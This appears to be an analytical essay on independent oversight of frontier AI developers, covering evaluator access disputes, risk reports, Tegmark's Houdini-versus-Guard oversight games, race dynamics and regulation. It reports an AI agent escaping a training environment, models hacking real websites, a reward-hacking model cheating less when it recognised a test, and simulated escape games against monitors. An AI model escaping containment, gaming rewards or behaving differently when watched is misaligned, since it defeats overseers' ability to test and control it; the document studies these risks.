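Many safety researchers think OpenAI's programme falls well short of what Altman promised. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, complains that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages. Apollo must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with an employee who approaches it, unless OpenAI has approved that employee in advance. Von Arx values talking to employees because they "help you find your blind spots".

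The restriction on talking to employees seems to me the most damaging one in the agreements, because OceanGate's own director of engineering stopped the *Titan*'s dives in 2019.

Employees often know about a problem first, but they are less likely to raise a concern about a model if their employer will hear about the conversation. Apollo also can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo can say when OpenAI declines to confirm something, which gives OpenAI some reason not to refuse unreasonably.

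OpenAI replied to NPR that there are no standards yet for embedded evaluations and that it expects to deepen these relationships over time. It also said assessors can ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. This is a reasonable defence of a first trial, but it doesn't address the complaint that Altman promised more. Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access.

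Some of the sharpest criticism comes from people OpenAI fired in October. One of them, Tomek Korbak, had been METR's technical contact during the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise". Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in a letter to the company's oversight bodies, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, that the handling of their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to speak. They have an obvious grievance and acknowledge that other versions of events are circulating. But if their former colleagues are afraid to speak, outside reviewers will learn less from OpenAI's staff, whatever the agreements allow.

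By early December, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. Apollo's head of research, Alex Meinke, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training" (EconoTimes, *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot*, 2026). Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) had described a study of training, testing and internal use. OpenAI called Meinke's claim a mischaracterisation (Faisal, *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit*, 2026). Outsiders can't yet tell who is right. They know about the dispute only because Apollo had insisted on the right to explain the limits of its work.

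OpenAI says the four agreements are part of keeping its commitments under a voluntary White House accord, which calls for companies to appoint auditors by 31 December 2026. Mowshowitz finds this plausible, but suspects that OpenAI is using the accord to retreat from Altman's stronger promise. A company could meet the deadline by appointing an auditor who lacks access to the evidence or permission to report it.

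Government testers have no commercial stake in the result, but they can have the same trouble getting access. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that OpenAI said it had fixed a weakness in GPT-5.5's safeguards, but that the UK AI Security Institute could not properly test the final version. The public had only OpenAI's word that the fix worked. The US government's testing centre, CAISI, also examines models before release, and its results would be much less useful if it couldn't test the version the company releases.

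### A few reviews, by invitation

Three reviews are too few to show how often METR would reject a company's conclusion. If it rejected one in four, it would still accept three in a row 42% of the time. Two of the reviews are also not fully independent, since they concern the same model and the same survey of 16 people.

The companies also decide whether a review happens at all. When Anthropic's next big risk report came out in August 2026, the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps oversee the company, could have asked for an outside review but had not, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). A favourable review of a company that invited one is also weak evidence about companies that didn't, because a company is more likely to invite reviewers if it expects to do well.

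METR lists 15 reports since March 2023 on the abilities of particular models. It produced 12 of them in partnership with the developers. The other three covered models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Qwen. Anyone can download these models, so METR could test them without the companies' involvement.

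## Frontier AI decisions made on the developer's own judgment

AI companies choose when to invite a reviewer like METR, and they take many of their riskiest steps without one. This matters most when they can't undo the step. A developer can delete a model it has trained but not released, but it can't recall the model's weights, the numbers that make it work, once other people have downloaded them.

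### Four decisions, from most to least reversible

| Decision | What the developer can still undo | Documented case | Who decided, and on what evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training a model | Nearly everything, if the model stays contained | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models in September 2026 | OpenAI, after an AI agent escaped from a closed training environment |
| Using it inside the company | Access, but perhaps not its effects on later models | Anthropic put "Model 2" to internal use in 2026 and held it back from customers | Anthropic, after a short review based mostly on earlier versions |
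| Offering it as a service | Access, but not what users have already done with it | Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026 | Anthropic, on its own tests and audits and a survey of 16 employees |
| Publishing its weights | Nothing | OpenAI published gpt-oss in August 2025 | OpenAI, after trying to make the model as dangerous as it could |

Training is reversible only if the model can't affect the outside world during training and testing. OpenAI paused because one of its agents had escaped, and it says the pause came "at a real competitive cost", according to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*. Anthropic had a similar problem. Its models had unintended internet access in 141,006 runs of one evaluation, and in three incidents they hacked real websites. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic noticed only when events at OpenAI prompted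 it to review its records.

Anthropic considers Model 2 somewhat more capable than Mythos 5, but Axios' *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (2026) reports that the company doesn't plan to release it. Before using the model internally, Anthropic conducted a short review, which consisted mainly of discussions among senior people. It at first confined the model to places with better controls. Outsiders don't know why Anthropic isn't releasing it, but Mowshowitz suggests that it may be too specialised to sell, too dangerous, or too likely to speed up competitors.

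A model kept inside the company can still cause harm. If it helped build its successor and corrupted it, deleting the older model wouldn't repair the newer one. Anthropic uses other Claude models to monitor internal use, and its researchers read about 50 of the flagged records a week. The monitors may share blind spots with the models they monitor, and AI reviewers of scientific papers may have the same problem.

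Anthropic released Opus 4.6 on its own judgment that the risk was "very low but not negligible." In its February risk report, the company wrote that it did not believe the model had dangerous coherent goals or could deceive well enough to invalidate the company's evidence. A company can later withdraw a service or repair its safeguards, but neither step reverses what has already happened. Anthropic's filters against helping with biological weapons did not run on 133 million chats with contractors from May 2025 to April 2026, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. Turning the filters on could not remove any knowledge the contractors had already gained.

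OpenAI seems to have taken irreversibility seriously when it released gpt-oss. Anyone can retrain a published model to remove its safeguards, so Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, trained copies of gpt-oss to be as capable as possible at biology and hacking. Even these copies fell short of the level that OpenAI calls "High" risk. This bound is conservative, but it could still prove too low if somebody finds a better way to retrain the model, which OpenAI can't withdraw.

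### Why these arguments are harder to check than the physicists'

The physicists who asked whether an atomic bomb would ignite the atmosphere knew to calculate the ratio of energy lost to energy gained, because a fire goes out if it loses energy faster than it gains it. AI developers have no accepted theory that gives a comparable ratio for the danger of losing control of a model. Instead, they list ways things could go wrong and argue against each one. Anthropic's August 2026 report lists eight, such as a model poisoning the training data of its successors. Mowshowitz objects that the company built its defences with those eight in mind, so ruling them out is weak evidence about any risk not on the list.

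The theory of supervising such models is also immature. Researchers have proposed "scalable oversight", in which people or weaker AI systems supervise stronger ones. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found no documented case of a frontier developer using these methods in production. It also notes that nobody has demonstrated a full safety case for deploying a powerful model that might be working against its developer.

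Developers have partly made up for the missing theory with upper bounds on what a model can do. If a model fails at a task that is easier than causing a catastrophe, it presumably can't cause the catastrophe. But *We're actually running out of benchmarks to upper bound AI* warns that developers are running out of tests that could supply such bounds. A developer whose model passes every test can't use them to show the kind of safety margin that the physicists could still show when they assumed the worst about nitrogen.

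Unlike nitrogen, AI models can also behave differently when they are being tested. In one experiment, Anthropic trained an early version of Opus 4.8 to chase rewards by any means. The model cheated significantly less when the researchers presented the task as a test for cheating. It often wrote that it was holding back because the test seemed to call for it, and without those statements it would have looked honest.

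Evidence about AI also goes out of date quickly. Nitrogen fusion worked the same way in 1952 as in 1945, so the Oak Ridge measurements were still relevant to Trinity. By contrast, Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* finds that the best score on its index of model abilities grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two before. A careful study of one model may soon describe a model that hardly anyone uses. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute reported that frontier models are becoming harder to oversee.

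### The "Compton constant"

The physicist Max Tegmark, who with Nick Bostrom had found a flaw in the collider arguments, nonetheless wants AI developers to estimate the probability that powerful AI will escape human control. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, Baek and colleagues, 2025), which he co-wrote, calls this probability the "Compton constant". The paper describes the story about Compton's estimate for Trinity as apocryphal and gives the estimate as three in 100,000, ten times the figure in Pearl Buck's article.

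The Guardian's *AI firms warned to calculate threat of super intelligence* (2025) reported that Tegmark had calculated a 90% chance that a highly advanced AI would threaten humanity's survival. Tegmark's paper doesn't give that figure for real AI. The figure seems to come from the paper's experiments, in which language models played games against each other.

In each game, a "Houdini" tries to get past a "Guard". In one, the Houdini hides a fault in a computer program and the Guard looks for it. In another, a fictional AI tries to escape from its company over five simulated months, a monitor tries to stop it, and another model decides whether it got out. Engels and colleagues rated the players with the Elo system from chess. If H is the Houdini's rating at a game and G is the Guard's, then:

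P(Guard wins) = 1 ÷ (1 + 10^((H − G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points below its opponent wins about 9% of the time.

They then measured how skill at each game rises with a model's *general* ability, and projected what would happen if the Houdini led by 400 points in general ability. They allowed for a chain of Guards, in which people use a trusted model to check a slightly stronger one, then use that one to check the next, and so on. Every link has to hold, so the chance of success is the product of the chances at each link. With the best number of links, the Guards succeeded this often:

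| Game | Guards succeed | Guards fail |
|---|---|---|
| Debate, where a judge picks the correct side | 51.7% | 48.3% |
| Mafia, a party game about finding a hidden killer | 13.5% | 86.5% |
| Finding a hidden fault in a program | 10.0% | 90.0% |
| Preventing a simulated escape | 9.4% | 90.6% |

The paper's failure rates for hidden faults and simulated escapes come closest to Tegmark's 90%. The debate result isn't very reassuring, because a judge guessing at random would be right half the time.

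The 90% chance of losing control estimated from these games depends on several large assumptions. The researchers told the Houdinis to misbehave, so the figure assumes that a real AI would try to escape. If the chance of that were only one in ten, the same games would imply a risk of about 9%. The figure also assumes that the gap is 400 points, that the trends continue in a straight line beyond the models tested, that the links in the chain fail independently and that escaping in a story is like escaping from a company. The risk could be higher if the gap is larger, since the Guards then do even worse. But the figure could also be too high, because in the escape game more capable models were better Guards but hardly better Houdinis.

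Engels and colleagues acknowledge that their games are simplified and present the work as a first step. So Tegmark's 90% is best understood as the result of one set of assumptions rather than a measurement.

The paper makes a more robust point about repeated risks. Suppose that developers have to bring a new superhuman system under control every τ years, and that each attempt fails with probability p. The chance of still being in control after t years is:

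P(t) = (1 − p)^(t/τ)

If a developer builds a new model every six months and each has a 10% chance of causing a loss of control, the chance of having lost control reaches 50% in a little over three years. If the chance is 1% per model, this takes about 34 years. A developer that considers 1% acceptable for one model should therefore ask how many more models it intends to build.

### A percentage or "very low"

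Developers could fairly reply that a percentage based on party games is no better than a judgment like "very low", and looks more exact than it is. Fouchier's figure of once in 33 billion years shows that an exact number can be of little use.

Outsiders can't check a risk rating if its terms are undefined. In August 2026 Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk from misaligned models to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents. It also revised its February rating from "very low" to "low". Mowshowitz doesn't think either term has a strict definition, so outsiders can't tell whether the company thinks the risk has doubled or grown a hundredfold. Other industries are more specific. Engels and colleagues cite an American limit for nuclear reactors of one case of core damage in 10,000 years. Without a definition, "very low" could describe a risk above that limit or far below it.

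OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* is clearer about severity. It counts a harm as severe if it kills or gravely injures thousands of people, or costs the economy hundreds of billions of dollars. Outsiders also need to know how likely the company thinks such a harm is.

One strength of Anthropic's August verdict is that it allows for error in the company's own arguments, roughly as Ord and colleagues recommend. Anthropic thought its arguments probably still supported "very low", but chose "low" because it had become less certain. It gave no numbers, so outsiders could not see how large the allowance was.

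A wide range with reasons seems better than a bare percentage or adjective. A developer that put the risk at between one in 10,000 and one in 100 per year would be admitting that it knew very little, but people could then ask whether the upper end was acceptable and what evidence would lower it. They could also compare developers. At present, according to Engels and colleagues, expert estimates of the chance of losing control range from negligible (Yann LeCun) through 10 to 20% (Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei) to high enough to be the default outcome (Geoffrey Hinton). These estimates are about future superintelligence, so Amodei's is consistent with his company rating its present models as low-risk.

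### The race argument

Many of the people who run frontier AI companies say they would like to slow down but can't safely do it alone. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) describes them asking governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. They argue that if one careful company stops, less careful companies will take the lead and the world will be no safer. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reports a similar argument about countries, that an American slowdown would hand the lead to China. A lot of money is also at stake, with roughly 40% of the stock market tied to AI.

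In the earlier example with a rival, hurrying made sense only if the rival was likely to act soon, was noticeably more careless, and would be stopped if someone else acted first. AI developers can plausibly claim that rivals will act soon. The claim that rivals are more careless is weaker, because the companies can't all be more careful than one another. The claim that acting first would stop rivals is the weakest, because when one company releases a better model, the others don't give up, and some may learn from it.

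Developers also make the better argument that a company at the frontier can study the most dangerous models and show others how to make them safer. This may well be true, but the company is a poor judge of it because the argument supports continuing its own business.

A related habit is to estimate the extra risk a model adds when competitors already have similar ones. Anthropic rightly estimates both this and the total risk. If five companies offered equally dangerous models, each could correctly say that withdrawing its own would change almost nothing, and the danger would remain.

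Some of the companies' staff distrust the argument. Alex Zhao, a research scientist at OpenAI, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers, including senior executives, asked the US government to help build the tools for a deliberate slowdown (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). People who wanted to race at any cost probably wouldn't sign such a petition, so it is some evidence that developers do feel trapped in the race.

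### Anthropic's promise to pause

From 2023, Anthropic's safety policy committed the company to pause if its models became more dangerous than its safeguards could handle. It dropped this unilateral commitment in February 2026. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *Time* that it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while its competitors raced ahead.

If Kaplan's prediction about competitors is right, a lone pause might have achieved little. But the promise was supposed to matter most when it was hard to keep, and the company could have foreseen competition when it made the promise. A commitment that the developer can rewrite when it becomes burdensome gives outsiders little assurance. Mowshowitz thinks developers should sometimes be able to relax their rules, but that the standard for doing so should be much higher than it is now, especially when a decision is pending.

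On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares went on sale to the public, the non-profit Center for AI Safety published a statement calling Anthropic "not a safe AI company". Its signers accuse Anthropic of warning against self-improving AI while racing to build it first, and the organisers also cite the change to the pause commitment. The organisers counted more than 1,000 signatures within a week, including Tegmark's. The signers ranged from safety researchers to people who want AI to advance faster, so they probably did not all object to the same thing. The organisers are right that Anthropic withdrew a promise, though the signatures can't show how dangerous its models are.

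### Limits that bind everyone

Twelve days later, in *People must remain in control of the future*, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI proposed that the developers jointly limit how capable superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) may become relative to humans. The limits could loosen as safety methods improve. A developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold, and the first threshold would depend on whether people could still monitor what the models were doing.

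This would put the burden of proof on the developer, unlike at Cannikin. But Altman and Brockman do not say where the first limit should be, who would check that companies kept to it, or what would happen to one that didn't. In a short commentary, *People must remain in control of the future*, Downes (2026) calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. Downes is right if each company decides when to move its own limit, but the criticism is too harsh if somebody else decides, because a movable limit can then still restrain the company.

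The proposal also needs a common measure for all companies. OpenAI suggests perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text, with lower scores being better. Developers can calculate it after "pretraining", when a model learns from a huge collection of text. Pachocki (2026) had published OpenAI's own scores a week earlier in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, even though they let competitors see how OpenAI's models compare with their own.

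Kaplan replied on 4 December. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomes the idea and publishes Anthropic's scores in return, but argues that the measure (which he calls pretraining loss) has serious drawbacks as a limit. A Chinese news report, 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), gives his figures. They compare OpenAI's models on Anthropic's internal index of overall ability:

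- GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but o1 scores 142.5 on the index and GPT-4o only 127. The difference comes from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training that the loss does not measure.
- GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3, so a limit would have stopped GPT-4.5 first. But o3 is the more capable model, with 149 points to 137.

Kaplan adds that a company could easily make its loss look worse without weakening the model. A limit on pretraining alone would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which he thinks is more likely to make models pursue the wrong aims. Anthropic has evidence that faulty reinforcement-learning exercises contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan would therefore also track a model's overall ability after training, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

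Kaplan's objections seem right, and the comparison of GPT-4.5 with o3 is hard to rebut. Still, his additional measures are harder to define than perplexity, and companies could argue about them for years. Both companies also have a stake in which measure is chosen, because any measure will stop some developers sooner than others. A combination of measures looks more promising, as long as someone outside the companies takes the measurements.

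### What the law requires

California's Senate Bill 53, in force since January 2026, doesn't require anyone outside a company to assess its models. The largest developers must publish a framework that describes how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks and the safeguards against them. When they release a new frontier model, they must also disclose to what extent outside evaluators were involved, but they could lawfully report that none were. An earlier draft would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, but legislators removed this requirement.

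*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) defends the general design. The state trusts companies to choose their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and gives government bodies power to verify companies' claims. This produces information that legislators can use later. New York and Illinois have followed with similar frameworks. The approach is a reasonable way to learn about risks that develop slowly, but it offers less protection against a single irreversible mistake, because the evidence may arrive after the mistake has been made.

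The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, is stricter. Signing it is voluntary, but companies that sign can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. They agree to have qualified independent evaluators test their most capable models for each major risk, in addition to running their own tests. They may skip the independent tests if the model is no more dangerous than one that has already been through the process.

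The code also covers a developer that can't find a qualified evaluator. The developer must have started looking early, for example with a public call open for 20 working days, which leaves a record that outsiders can check. If it finds nobody suitable, it may go ahead without an outside evaluation, but it must count the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risk is acceptable.
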